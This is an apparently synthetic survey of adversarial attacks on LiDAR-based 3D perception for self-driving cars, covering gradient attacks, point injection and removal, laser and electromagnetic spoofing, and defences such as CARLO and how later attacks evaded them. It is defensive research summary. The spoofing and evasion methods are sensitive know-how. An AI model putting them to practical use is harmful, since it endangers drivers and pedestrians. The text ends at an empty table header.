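# Adversarial robustness of 3D perception for autonomous driving and navigation: which sensing tasks have been tested and which have not

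## What 3D perception computes and what an adversarial test measures

Self-driving cars and many mobile robots rely on 3D perception, in which sensors measure the surrounding space in three dimensions and neural networks turn the measurements into objects, labels, motion and position. Its adversarial robustness is how well the outputs stay correct when somebody alters the input to cause an error. Researchers found in 2013 that small deliberate changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and in 2018 that networks that process 3D data directly had the same weakness. Later work has moved from single objects towards whole street scenes, and it has tested some of the tasks a vehicle depends on far more thoroughly than others.

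### How a laser scan reaches a network

Most of this work concerns LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Learning-Based LiDAR Super-Resolution for Autonomous Driving* (Goo, Zeng and Boehm, 2026) describes the usual automotive design, in which 16 to 128 laser beams spin through a full circle. Each pulse's travel time gives a range, the beam's direction gives two angles, and together they fix a point in space. One turn produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surrounding surfaces, each usually with a measured brightness. The points have no natural order, they become sparser with distance, and there are none in the area hidden behind an object such as a parked van.

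Networks take in this data in four main forms. The most direct is the raw list of points. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, designed a network for exactly that. Shuffling the list must not change the answer, so PointNet passes every point through the same function *h* and then keeps, for each feature, only the largest value that any point produced:

$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}) \approx \gamma\big(\max_i h(x_i)\big)$$

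Another function, γ, maps these maxima to a class. Because γ uses only the maxima, a limited set of "critical points" determines the output, and removing the other points would not change it.

Other networks divide space into a grid. Voxel networks use small boxes, summarise the points in each box and process the result with 3D convolutions, which are slow. Pillar networks divide only the ground plane, so each cell is a vertical column. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) used columns 16 cm on a side, ran a simplified PointNet on the points in each one and arranged the results as a flat image for an ordinary 2D network. Its detector processed 62 scans a second, compared with 4.4 for the earlier VoxelNet. About 97% of the columns in a typical 64-beam scan are empty. When a column holds too many points, the network keeps a random sample.

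A range image keeps the sensor's own view. Each pixel stores a distance, and a point's direction decides which pixel it lands in. For an image *W* pixels wide and *H* high, and a sensor that sees from elevation Θ_min to Θ_max, the column *u* and row *v* are

$$u = \frac{W}{2} - \frac{W}{2\pi}\arctan2(y,x), \qquad v = \frac{H}{\Theta_{\max}-\Theta_{\min}}\left(\Theta_{\max} - \arctan\frac{z}{\sqrt{x^2+y^2}}\right)$$

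The projection loses information because rounding to whole pixels shifts points slightly and, as Goo and colleagues point out, several echoes of one pulse fall into the same pixel. An added point can therefore replace a real one. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) divides LiDAR detectors more finely, into six families, because some designs flatten the scene into a top-down grid and others combine points with voxels.

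Voxel and pillar networks assign points to grid cells. A shift of two centimetres usually leaves a point in the same cell, and the assignment step gives an attacker no useful gradient to follow. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) note in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that grid encoders often filter out the point-by-point noise produced by attacks borrowed from image research. An attack that works on raw points may therefore do little to a voxel or pillar network, regardless of how well the network has learned its task.

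### The tasks

A driving or navigation system runs several computations on point clouds:

- Detection draws a 3D box around each car, pedestrian or cyclist and names its class.
- Semantic segmentation gives every point a class, such as road, building or vehicle.
- Scene flow estimation gives every point a 3D motion vector between two consecutive scans; end-point error is its usual score.
- Tracking links detections over time, so that each object keeps one identity.
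- Trajectory prediction estimates where each tracked object will be in the next few seconds.
- Localization estimates the vehicle's own position; SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) builds the map at the same time.
- Action recognition classifies what a person is doing from a sequence of scans or body positions.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's software as a graph of components, each running at its own rate. On a drone, detection might process 30 camera frames a second while a 3D map updates twice a second. Components feed one another, so a false box from the detector can cause errors in the tracker and planner. A tracker that combines many scans can also filter out the error. Testing the detector alone cannot show whether the error will spread or be filtered out.

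### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial input is the solution, usually an approximate one, to a constrained maximisation. Take a point cloud *P* with correct output *y*, a network *f*, a loss *L* that grows as the output gets worse, and a measure *D* of how far two clouds differ. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{P'} \; L(f(P'),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(P,P') \le \epsilon$$

that is, the largest error within a limited change. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing LiDAR models, sets up its point-shifting attack on detectors this way: the attack raises the detection loss while no point moves further than ε. Besides moving points, an attacker may inject false ones or remove real ones. Many papers turn the problem round and search for the smallest change that produces a chosen error. Maximising tells a tester how much damage a fixed budget buys, and minimising gives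 the price of one particular mistake.

Natural corruption is degradation that nobody designed, such as rain, sensor noise or missing beams. ModelNet40-C, a corrupted version of a standard object dataset, contains 15 kinds, which *MAMVI* (2026) groups into transformations, noise and changes in density. A corruption test reports average performance over a sample of such conditions, while an adversarial test searches for the worst case, which can be bad even when the average is good. Every vehicle encounters rain and few will encounter an attacker, so in terms of frequency it is reasonable for *ModelNet40-E* (2025) to call robustness to corruption "arguably more critical for real-world deployment". But that doesn't justify treating a corruption score as evidence of robustness to attacks.

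Qi and colleagues proved that PointNet's output stays the same as long as the critical points survive and any extra points stay inside a certain region. They took this to explain the network's robustness to noise and missing data, but an attacker can get around the guarantee by moving the critical points or adding points outside the region.

### Access and scores

The result of an attack depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Without gradients, an attacker can query the model repeatedly, or build the adversarial input on a substitute network and hope that it transfers, meaning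 that it also fools the real model. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack is easier because any wrong answer counts.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended error. For untargeted classification, *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the percentage of altered inputs whose predicted label differs from the true one. This formula gives a success rate of 12.4% before any attack if the classifier is right 87.6% of the time on clean data, unless the tester first excludes the objects the classifier gets wrong. Chandorkar and colleagues report the same inflation in detection, where papers also define success differently.

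Intersection over union (IoU) compares a predicted box with the true one by dividing their overlap by their combined extent. If a predicted box is the right size but sits one metre too far forward on a four-metre car, the boxes share three metres out of a combined five, so the IoU is 0.6. A benchmark sets a rule, often an IoU threshold, for when a predicted box counts as correct. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages that score over classes.

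Averaging over classes can hide a failure on one of them. PointPillars scored 66.19 mAP in bird's-eye view on the KITTI driving benchmark at moderate difficulty, the mean of 86.10 for cars, 50.23 for pedestrians and 62.25 for cyclists. An attack that made it miss every cyclist but did not affect the other classes would still leave a score of about 45. Clean scores also vary between detectors, from 35.9 to 70.5 mAP among those that Chandorkar and colleagues tested on the nuScenes driving dataset, so a ten-point drop would be more than a quarter of the lowest score but about a seventh of the highest.

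### Classifying single objects

The field began with a simpler problem than any of these tasks. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) attacked PointNet on ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 classes. They sampled 1,024 points from each object's surface. With full access to the network, they tried to make it misclassify 250 test objects from ten classes as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 2,250 targeted attempts. The attack succeeded every time when it shifted existing points slightly, and also when it added scattered points, starting them at critical positions and then adjusting them. Adding one compact cluster of points succeeded in 78.8% of attempts, and adding three clusters succeeded in 99.3%.

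When Xiang and colleagues fed the shifted or scattered-point clouds to two other networks, PointNet++ and DGCNN, only between 1.9% and 8.9% caused any error. Even a second PointNet trained from different starting weights misclassified only 5.5% of the shifted clouds, though clusters fooled it 48.3% of the time. The smallest changes had exploited one network's particular weights more than any general weakness in recognizing 3D shapes.

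In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) mainly tested whether attacks built on one network also work on others. They built eleven untargeted attacks on a substitute PointNet, under common limits, and ran them against eight networks. Undefended networks averaged 67.06% accuracy under attack, and the best combination of defences raised this to 83.45%. Because most point-shifting attacks had average success rates below 25%, Ji and colleagues concluded that much earlier work might not carry over to real conditions.

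That conclusion needs care because the averages appear to pool defended and undefended networks. PGD, an attack that repeats small gradient steps, reduced the undefended networks' accuracy from 87–90% to 9.8–34.3%. At the other end of the list, the 2018 shifting attack has a success rate of 12.49%, but nearly all of that comes from errors the networks make without an attack. It lowered the undefended networks' mean accuracy only from 89.1% to 87.8%.

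Later black-box figures are much higher. Zhao and colleagues report 86 to 87% success against three networks using a generative model that adds adversarial points. One of their comparison attacks, an iterated gradient attack built on PointNet, fooled PointNet++, CurveNet and PointConv 76 to 78% of the time. The corresponding attack in the 2023 benchmark left the same three undefended networks with error rates of 13 to 19%, but Zhao and colleagues allowed twice the change per point and sampled twice as many points, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Transfer remains a research problem. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) extends transfer attacks to newer designs such as Point Transformer and Mamba3D, and *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) still describes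 white-box perturbations as too closely tied to the gradients of the network that produced them.

Undefended classifiers remain weak against attackers who have full access to the model. In *APC*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran eleven white-box attacks on ModelNet40 and seven on ScanObjectNN, a set of real scanned objects. They then tried a small network that moves the altered points back before classification.

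| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy, no defence (%) | Under attack, no defence (%) | Under attack, with APC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 87.6 | 6.0 | 84.7 |
| ModelNet40 | PointNet++ | 89.1 | 41.4 | 84.9 |
| ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 90.1 | 14.6 | 83.4 |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet | 80.4 | 9.4 | 76.1 |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet++ | 86.5 | 43.7 | 82.9 |
| ScanObjectNN | DGCNN | 87.4 | 17.4 | 81.9 |

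The recovery is impressive, but the attacks that Jung and colleagues describe target the classifier alone, and the defence then cleans up the result. An attacker who knew about the defence could target both together and might do considerably better.

### From an object to a street

A classifier receives one object, already separated from its surroundings, and assigns it one label. A detector receives the whole scene and must first find the object, so unlike a classifier it can miss a car, report one that isn't there, or put the box in the wrong place. Scenes also contain more points than single objects. *Geometry-Preserving Blind Watermarking for Raw 3D Point Clouds* (2026) uses 1,024 points for a ModelNet40 object and 20,000 to 100,000 for a scene from SemanticKITTI, a dataset of street scans.

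ModelNet40 objects are also complete and clean, while a LiDAR captures only the near side of a car, and often only part of that. ScanObjectNN is somewhat closer to LiDAR data. Its clouds have clutter, gaps and occlusions, which *Semantic Privacy Protection with Utility Preservation for 3D Point Clouds* (2026) contrasts with synthetic models, but each cloud is still a single object of 1,024 points. Nothing in the table suggests that these flaws protect a classifier.

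Object tests are relevant to driving in one respect, because the PointPillars encoder contains a simplified PointNet and uses the same max pooling. This similarity is a reason to test such a detector, but it is not enough to predict the result, because the grid, the random sampling in crowded columns and the later layers also affect whether moving a point makes the detector miss a box.

The size of the permitted change is another obstacle. Xiang and colleagues scaled every object to fit a ball of radius one. On that scale, the limit of 0.16 in the 2023 benchmark would let each point on a four-metre car move up to about a third of a metre along each axis. A real attacker would have to produce such shifts through the sensor or by altering the object. Xiang and colleagues noted that how to add their points in the real world was still an open question.

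## Choosing the attacker and the change made to the point cloud

Every adversarial test makes assumptions about the attacker. *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, by Chi, Msahli and colleagues, divides them into goal, knowledge and capability. The goal might be to hide a real car or to create a false one. Knowledge ranges from the network's parameters to what is visible from the street, such as the make of the LiDAR on the roof. Capability covers what the attacker can alter (data in a file, objects on the road or signals that reach the sensor) and whether they can afford an identical sensor to practise on.

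White-box attacks on detectors can fail to transfer, just as those on classifiers did. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) tested 20 sets of false points that a white-box attack had optimised against Apollo 5.0, the detector in Baidu's open driving software. All 20 fooled Apollo, but none fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN, a detector that works on raw points. They then developed an attack that can be built without using a detector. It renders the few points a LiDAR would receive from a half-hidden car and places them in the open, a few metres in front of the vehicle. With 60 such points, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three detectors.

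Papers use "black-box" both for this attack and for one that sends thousands of altered scans to the network and reads its scores. Somebody at the roadside can carry out the first attack but can hardly send thousands of scans to a passing car's network, so a test report should state how many queries the attack made and what the network returned.

*LiDAR-SHIELD* calls white-box attacks an "upper bound" on adversarial risk. These attacks do assume the most knowledge an attacker could have, but they don't set an upper bound on damage. A longer search might find a worse input than the one a gradient attack found, and if the attack found nothing, a harmful input may still exist.

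### Moving, adding and removing points

Take a point cloud *P* = {*p*₁, …, *p*_N}. Point perturbation moves each point by a small vector δ, injection adds a set *Z* of false points, and removal keeps only part of the cloud:

$$P' = \{p_i+\delta_i\},\ \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon \qquad\quad P' = P\cup Z,\ |Z|\le K \qquad\quad P'\subset P,\ |P\setminus P'|\le K$$

As before, ε limits each shift, and *K* is the largest number of points that the attacker may add or delete. *LiDAR-SHIELD* computes how sensitive the detection loss is to each point's position and deletes the most influential points first. It also first places added points at the most influential locations, then adjusts their positions.

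The limit ε means little without a unit and a way of measuring distance. If it applies to each coordinate separately, a point can move 1.73 times as far as it could under the same limit on straight-line distance. Mistakes with units are worse. If a tester scales a street scene with a radius of 50 metres to a ball of radius one, as is usual for single objects, and copies a limit of 0.05 from an object test, every point can move 2.5 metres, more than the width of a car. Such an attack will almost certainly succeed, but it will also destroy the shape of the object it was supposed to disguise. Even a sensible limit in metres suits some classes better than others, because 30 cm is a small shift on a lorry but about half the width of a pedestrian.

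For injection, *LiDAR-SHIELD* limits the Chamfer distance, which compares whole clouds. A common form is

$$CD(P,P') = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{p'\in P'}\|p-p'\|^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{p'\in P'}\min_{p\in P}\|p'-p\|^2$$

though some papers leave out the square or one of the sums. That choice matters. When an attacker only deletes points, every remaining point has an exact match in the original, so the second sum is zero. A tester who computes only that sum will find that deleting an entire car costs nothing.

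Both sums are also averages, so they can hide large changes to a few points. In a scan of 100,000 points, 100 false points that are each five metres from anything real add about 0.025 m² to the second sum. The value would be the same if every point were 16 cm from its nearest original. Since 60 points can be enough to create a false car, a Chamfer limit on a whole scene needs to be combined with a limit on the number of false points.

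Some attacks have no fixed limit. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, give the general form as minimising

$$L = L_{adv} + \lambda L_{per}$$

where the first term falls as the attack gets closer to its goal, the second grows with the size of the change, and λ sets the price of changing the cloud. Nothing stops such an attack from making a very large change when the goal is hard to reach, so the tester has to measure the finished inputs and report how far the points moved.

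### One step of FGSM and two of PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest white-box attack. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every coordinate by the full limit in the direction that raises the loss:

$$P' = P + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_P L)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of length α, computes the gradient again after each one, and pulls back any point that has left its permitted region. With *g* for each point's gradient scaled to length one, and Π for the pulling back,

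$$P^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(P^t + \alpha\, g^t\big)$$

This example uses three points on the back of a car, with *x* pointing away from the sensor, *y* to the left and *z* up. The limit is 5 cm and the PGD step is 4 cm. The gradients are invented.

| Point | First gradient | FGSM shift (cm) | PGD shift, step 1 (cm) | Second gradient | PGD shift, step 2 (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | (5, −5, 0) | (2.4, −3.2, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (3.5, −3.5, 0) |
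| B | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 5) |
| C | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (−5, 0, 5) | (−2.4, 0, 3.2) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.7, 0, 4.9) |

For point A, the two PGD steps add up to (5.6, −5.6, 0), a distance of 7.9 cm. Multiplying this displacement by 5/7.9 brings the point back to the 5 cm limit. Point C shows why repeating the step helps. After the first step, the *x* component of its gradient has changed sign, so moving closer to the sensor no longer raises the loss. FGSM moved C the full 5 cm in that direction without recomputing the gradient. It also moved A and C a straight-line distance of 7.1 cm each, because its usual limit applies to each coordinate separately.

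*LiDAR-SHIELD* runs PGD on the points for detectors and on the range image for segmentation networks. Changing a pixel's distance in a range image moves the point along its beam. But many networks also receive *x*, *y* and *z* as separate layers, and an attack that changes each layer independently can produce a pixel whose position does not match its distance.

### Searching without gradients

*LiDAR-SHIELD* includes two attacks that need only the network's outputs. One of them, Square Attack, changes the values in a randomly placed square of the range image, queries the network and keeps the change if the loss rises.

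The other, LiDAttack, targets detectors with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate changes, scores each by querying the detector, and builds the next generation by combining and randomly altering the best. LiDAttack adds simulated annealing, a rule that sometimes accepts a worse candidate, typically with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where *d* is the drop in score. The "temperature" *T* falls during the search, so the algorithm can escape dead ends early on and accepts fewer worse candidates later.

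An attack's result is hard to interpret without a control that makes random changes within the same limit. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) shifted the points in KITTI scans by random distances of up to 10 cm along their beams, and all five detectors tested kept more than 92% of their average precision on clean scans. An optimised attack with a 10 cm limit has to do clearly more damage than that before the damage can be attributed to the optimisation.

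The natural control for an injection attack is to add points without optimising them. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes several such attempts on Apollo, none of which produced a false obstacle. Sun and colleagues found that unoptimised points fooled the later Apollo 5.0, but not the other two detectors they tested. The control therefore has to be rerun for every network and version.

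### Changes that a sensor could record

A file can hold a point anywhere. A LiDAR measures only along its beams, and a solid surface normally hides whatever is behind it on the same beam. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, a benchmark that simulates spoofing on recorded drives from Waymo's dataset, enforce both rules. They sort all points into a grid of about 2,650 horizontal directions by 64 beams. If a false point lies behind every real point in its cell, they discard it. If it lies in front, it hides the real points behind it, apart from a 1% chance that one survives as a second echo. Injection through a sensor therefore looks more like

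$$P' = (P\setminus H_Z)\cup Z$$

where *H_Z* is the set of real points that the false ones hide. The plain union lets an attacker add a car without losing the road behind it, and no ordinary scan would look like that.

### How far physical attacks have got

Laser spoofing works because many LiDARs cannot distinguish a foreign pulse from their own echo, so an attacker can time a pulse to create a point at a chosen distance. Zhang and colleagues report that the number of points attackers could inject grew from 140 in 2020 to 4,200 in 2023, and to 16,000 with electromagnetic interference. The figure of 140 is too low. Sun and colleagues, whom Zhang and colleagues cite for it, give their limit as 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10°. *PLA-LiDAR* (2023), the source of the 4,200 figure, also describes its result as 20 times that of earlier work, which fits 200 much better than 140.

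The last jump came from electromagnetic interference, which disturbs the sensor's electronics directly instead of passing through its optics as a laser does. Jin and colleagues used it to inject over 16,000 points into a 16-beam LiDAR. They note that such counts are comparable only for the same sensor at the same rotation speed, and on that basis the laser record is 3,000. Most of the difference comes from coverage, because the interference acted on almost the full circle and a laser reaches less than 35° of it. If the 3,000 points fill a 35° sector, that is about 86 per degree, compared with 46 for the interference. The larger total formed a wall around the sensor, so it does not show that an attacker can now build a more detailed false car. Jin and colleagues also injected a pedestrian-shaped pattern, but the detector tests in *ATLAS* use only 100 to 1,000 false points, a reasonable range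 for one object.

Interference can also distort distances, erase points or shut the sensor down until someone restarts it. Jin and colleagues tested it on five commercial LiDARs. All five lost points, and two lost the entire cloud. Only two, both older models, shut down, and only when the source was half a metre away or less.

Distance and speed limit these attacks more than point counts do. The interference hid a parked car from a detector up to 5.5 metres from the LiDAR. With the victim moving at under 10 km/h, it hid the attacker's car in 436 of 500 frames when the attacker drove close by. It did so in 167 of 200 frames when the attacker stood at the roadside within four metres. A car at 60 km/h covers four metres in about a quarter of a second, enough time for two or three LiDAR scans at the usual rate of ten per second.

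In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried to close that gap by building a system that detects, tracks and aims at a moving vehicle. They demonstrated laser spoofing on one travelling at 60 km/h. Their attack removes points, and it works even on recent LiDARs that mark their pulses with a "fingerprint" to reject pulses from other sources. Zhang and colleagues restate the measured removal rates as 97 to 100% of points in sectors from 10° to 40° wide, and 90% at 50° and 60°. At 20 metres, a 10° sector is 3.5 metres across, which is wide enough to cover the back of a car. The attack does not work on every scan because the equipment sometimes misses the sensor's pulse; how often depends on distance. A simulation that deletes the target in every frame therefore overstates what Sato and colleagues achieved.

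Removal attacks matter more as sensors improve. Five of the nine LiDARs that Guesmi and Shafique compare, all from 2019 or later, randomize the timing of their pulses, which makes false points hard to place. But an attacker who wants to hide a car only needs to make the sensor lose the true echo. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) had already introduced a removal attack for these newer designs, so a tester who models only injection, or only an old 16-beam sensor, is testing against a weaker attacker than the published ones.

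An attacker can also leave the signals alone and put an object on the road. Its shape has to work wherever the beams happen to fall. At the horizontal resolution used in *ATLAS*, neighbouring measurements are about 5 cm apart at 20 metres, so a small bump may fall between them, and the pattern of hits changes as the car approaches. Chi and colleagues describe a common remedy, expectation over transformation, which optimises the average result over many simulated views instead of a single one:

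$$\max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(\mathrm{scan}(s,t)),\,y)\big]$$

where *s* is the object's shape and *t* a position and angle drawn from a set *T*. A change to one recorded scan that ignores this is a digital attack, even if all the altered points lie on an object.

The newest attack uses a film that bends light by a fixed angle, without changing the scene or the signals' timing. Calipari, Kühr and colleagues, whose abstract appears in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), placed the film over a LiDAR and a camera. They tested this "perspective-shift attack" in simulation, in the laboratory and on a research vehicle. A 20° shift seriously disturbed LiDAR-based estimates of the vehicle's own motion and camera-based lane detection, but it barely changed object detectors' confidence.

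This is consistent with the geometry, because each object keeps its shape but appears in another direction. A car 20 metres away shows up about seven metres from its true position. A limit of 5 or 10 cm per point would rule out the attack, and a score based on detector confidence would not reveal it. To test for it, the tester has to measure position error and assume an attacker who can touch the vehicle.

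### Rain

Most spoofing experiments assume dry weather. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, model the strength of an echo from a surface of reflectivity ρ at distance *z*, in rain of *R* millimetres an hour, as

$$P_r(z) = \frac{\rho}{z^2}\exp(-2aR^b z), \qquad a=0.01,\ b=0.6$$

By this formula, an echo from a real object 20 metres away keeps about 5% of its dry strength in heavy rain of 30 mm an hour. The formula includes a factor of two because the pulse crosses the rain twice. An attacker's signal crosses it only once, so rain should weaken it less, leaving about 21%.

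Capraru and colleagues calculate that the attacker still has a working range of at least six metres in all the rain they modelled. But that figure is doubtful, because their equation for light crossing the rain once has the same exponent as their equation for light crossing it twice.

Heavy rain helps the attacker by thinning the point cloud. On a wet road in heavy rain, the number of ground points beyond 12 metres fell by more than 90%, and a car at 13 metres returned only 50 to 100 points. Ten to twenty well-placed false points could then make several detectors report a car. Rain may not explain the whole drop from the 60 points used in 2020, because Capraru and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the best positions, and such a search might have reduced the number in dry weather too.

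### Attackers who know about the defence

A tester has to let the attacker respond to the defence. If the defence repairs the cloud with a function *r* before the network *f* sees it, as Jung and colleagues' defence does, the attack should aim at both together. If it raises an alarm when some score *A* exceeds a threshold τ, the attack has to stay below that threshold:

$$\max_{P'} L\big(f(r(P')),\,y\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{P'} L\big(f(P'),\,y\big)\ \text{ subject to }\ A(P')\le\tau$$

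with the same limits on the change as before. When the defence has no usable gradient, for example because it deletes points outright, a black-box search can take the place of PGD.

Sun and colleagues designed the defense CARLO around the fact that a solid car blocks the beams that hit it. Sixty false points block hardly anything, so the scan still contains real points inside and behind the supposed car, and CARLO rejects the detection. It reduced the mean success rate of their attack from around 80% to 5.5%. SVF, a redesigned network that makes more use of the sensor's own view, reduced it to 2.3%. Sun and colleagues described both as resilient to attackers who adapt.

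Later attackers got past these defences by placing the points differently. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* introduced the frustum attack, which puts false points in line with a real object so that camera and LiDAR still agree. According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, the attack evades CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher, which checks whether an object casts a plausible shadow in the scan. Adding sensors doesn't rule out attacks either. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, demonstrates a combined infrared and LiDAR attack on a system that merges several sensors, although only in simulation.

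Rain defeats CARLO in a simpler way. A wet road returns so few points that almost none appear behind the false car. Capraru and colleagues found that the measured share of points behind the car was usually zero for false cars of up to 20 points. In their analysis, ShadowCatcher accepted false cars as real. An adaptive attacker could wait for bad weather, so defences need to be tested in those conditions.

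The more recent *MirrorGuard* (2026) looks for phantom objects created by roadside mirrors, which are darker than the background at the same distance. Its evaluation is more demanding and assumes an attacker who knows the design and all the parameters. In recordings, phantoms reached only 0.14 to 0.17 times the background's brightness, and even a white car reflected in the mirror gave 0.135. Making the phantoms about twice as bright did not delay detection in any of 18 simulated drives. The attacker could also place a phantom next to a real object to try to make the defence delete both, but the defence removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's.

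The people who built the defence chose these two countermoves, and phantoms at twice the recorded brightness are still only about a third as bright as the background. Someone else might find a brighter source or an untried countermove, as happened with CARLO.

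## Choosing the dataset

Most attacks on driving networks start from a recorded scan, so the recording limits what the test can show. KITTI is the oldest of the commonly used datasets. In *Vision meets Robotics*, Geiger, Lenz and colleagues describe driving a car with a 64-beam LiDAR around Karlsruhe, Germany, on five days in autumn 2011. The sensor turned ten times a second and captured about 120,000 points per turn, with distances accurate to 2 cm. An attack that moves points by 5 cm is therefore only 2.5 times the sensor's own error. All the drives took place in daytime, and they named night, fog and rain as conditions to add later, so KITTI alone can't show whether an attack gets easier in the rain.

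The LiDAR scans 360° around the vehicle, but the labels cover only objects within the roughly 90° view of one forward camera, so about three quarters of each scan has no boxes. If a detector reports a car behind the vehicle, the labels can't be used to check whether the car is real, so a tester who injects a false car should put it in front.

### What "tested on KITTI" can mean

KITTI is a family of benchmarks built from the same drives. Its *Object Detection Evaluation* pages describe three benchmarks, for boxes in the camera image, boxes in 3D and boxes seen from above, which all use the same 7,481 training and 7,518 test frames. Other benchmarks cover tracking, odometry (estimating the vehicle's own motion) and scene flow. Two papers that report a test on KITTI can therefore differ in both the task and the data they used.

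The odometry drives also provide more temporal context because they are continuous, while KITTI supplies only the three frames (0.3 seconds) before each detection frame. Some newer detectors combine up to 32 scans, more than the detection benchmark can provide.

The scene-flow benchmark is the furthest from ordinary LiDAR data. KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015* has 200 training and 200 test scenes, each with four colour images, and scores results pixel by pixel. *Attack on Scene Flow using Point Clouds* (2024), which applied FGSM and PGD to this task, describes 200 scenes as too few for training, so it trained its networks on FlyingThings3D and tested them on both datasets. Mayer, Ilg and colleagues (2016) introduced FlyingThings3D, a synthetic dataset of flying objects, with 21,818 training frames and 4,248 test frames.

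### Where the scene-flow points come from

*Attack on Scene Flow using Point Clouds* took its points from datasets it describes as stereo image datasets. The description is accurate for FlyingThings3D, where the depth comes from the rendering software, but only partly accurate for KITTI. Menze and Geiger, in *Object Scene Flow for Autonomous Vehicles*, built the KITTI benchmark for algorithms that read stereo images, but most of its true depth came from a laser. They merged seven scans into a dense background and removed everything that moved. Then they added the moving vehicles back by fitting one of 16 CAD models to each, and projected the result into the camera images. Other researchers later converted the annotated pixels back into 3D points. The laser measured most of the scene, but the resulting point clouds are unlike any that a LiDAR recorded.

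This history affects what an attack test can show. Menze and Geiger masked out pedestrians and cyclists because their bodies don't move rigidly, so the benchmark has nothing to say about them. Every point in the first cloud also has an exact partner in the second, which never happens with real scans. Testers usually draw 8,192 random points from each cloud, but Chodosh, Ramanan and Lucey (2023), in *Re-Evaluating LiDAR Scene Flow*, calculated that many pairs survive. With about 90,000 points per cloud, the expected number is

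$$\frac{8192 \times 8192}{90000} \approx 745$$

which is enough to pin down the few separate motions in a scene. An attack that shifts the first cloud breaks these exact matches. Some of the damage may therefore be peculiar to data that has them.

The vehicle models make moving points even easier to identify, because they cover moving cars with points much denser than those in the background. Chodosh and colleagues trained a small PointNet to find moving points from the first cloud alone, using only the area within 5 cm of each point. It reached an IoU of 0.83 for moving points on KITTI, compared with 0.16 on real scans from Argoverse. They also found that methods with lower errors on KITTI scene flow tended to have higher errors on moving points in real LiDAR data.

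A version called lidarKITTI attaches the annotated motion to the original LiDAR points. It covers the same 142 scenes; *SF3D-RGB* (2026) explains that researchers drop the other 58 because their annotations are incomplete or noisy. In *Weakly Supervised Learning of Rigid 3D Scene Flow* (2021), networks trained on FlyingThings3D did up to ten times worse on lidarKITTI than on the image-based version. Attacking a network that already fails on unaltered scans reveals very little about its robustness.

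Even the image-based version comes in two forms. Puy, Boulch and Marlet (2020) point out in *FLOT* that neither dataset supplies point clouds, so researchers extract their own, either dropping or keeping points that disappear from view in the second frame. Their network, also called FLOT, has an average error on KITTI of 0.056 metres without these hidden points and 0.110 with them. *Attack on Scene Flow using Point Clouds* lists clean errors of 0.110 for FLOT and 0.117 for another network, HPLFlowNet, but 0.117 is HPLFlowNet's published error without the hidden points. The attack may have been tested on different data for each network, which would make the paper's ranking of their robustness unreliable.

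### The other recordings

*SemanticKITTI* (Behley, Garbade et al., 2019) adds labels to the full 360-degree scans from KITTI's odometry drives. The labelling took over 1,700 hours. *SemanticPOSS* (Pan, Gao et al., 2020) uses the same format for scans from the Peking University campus. Its scans contain an average of 8.3 people, compared with 0.6 in SemanticKITTI.

The larger datasets for 3D bounding boxes are nuScenes (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) and the Waymo Open Dataset (*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). *UniFlow* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares both with Argoverse 2, which has two LiDARs.

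| Dataset | LiDAR | Scale | Labels | Examples of adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
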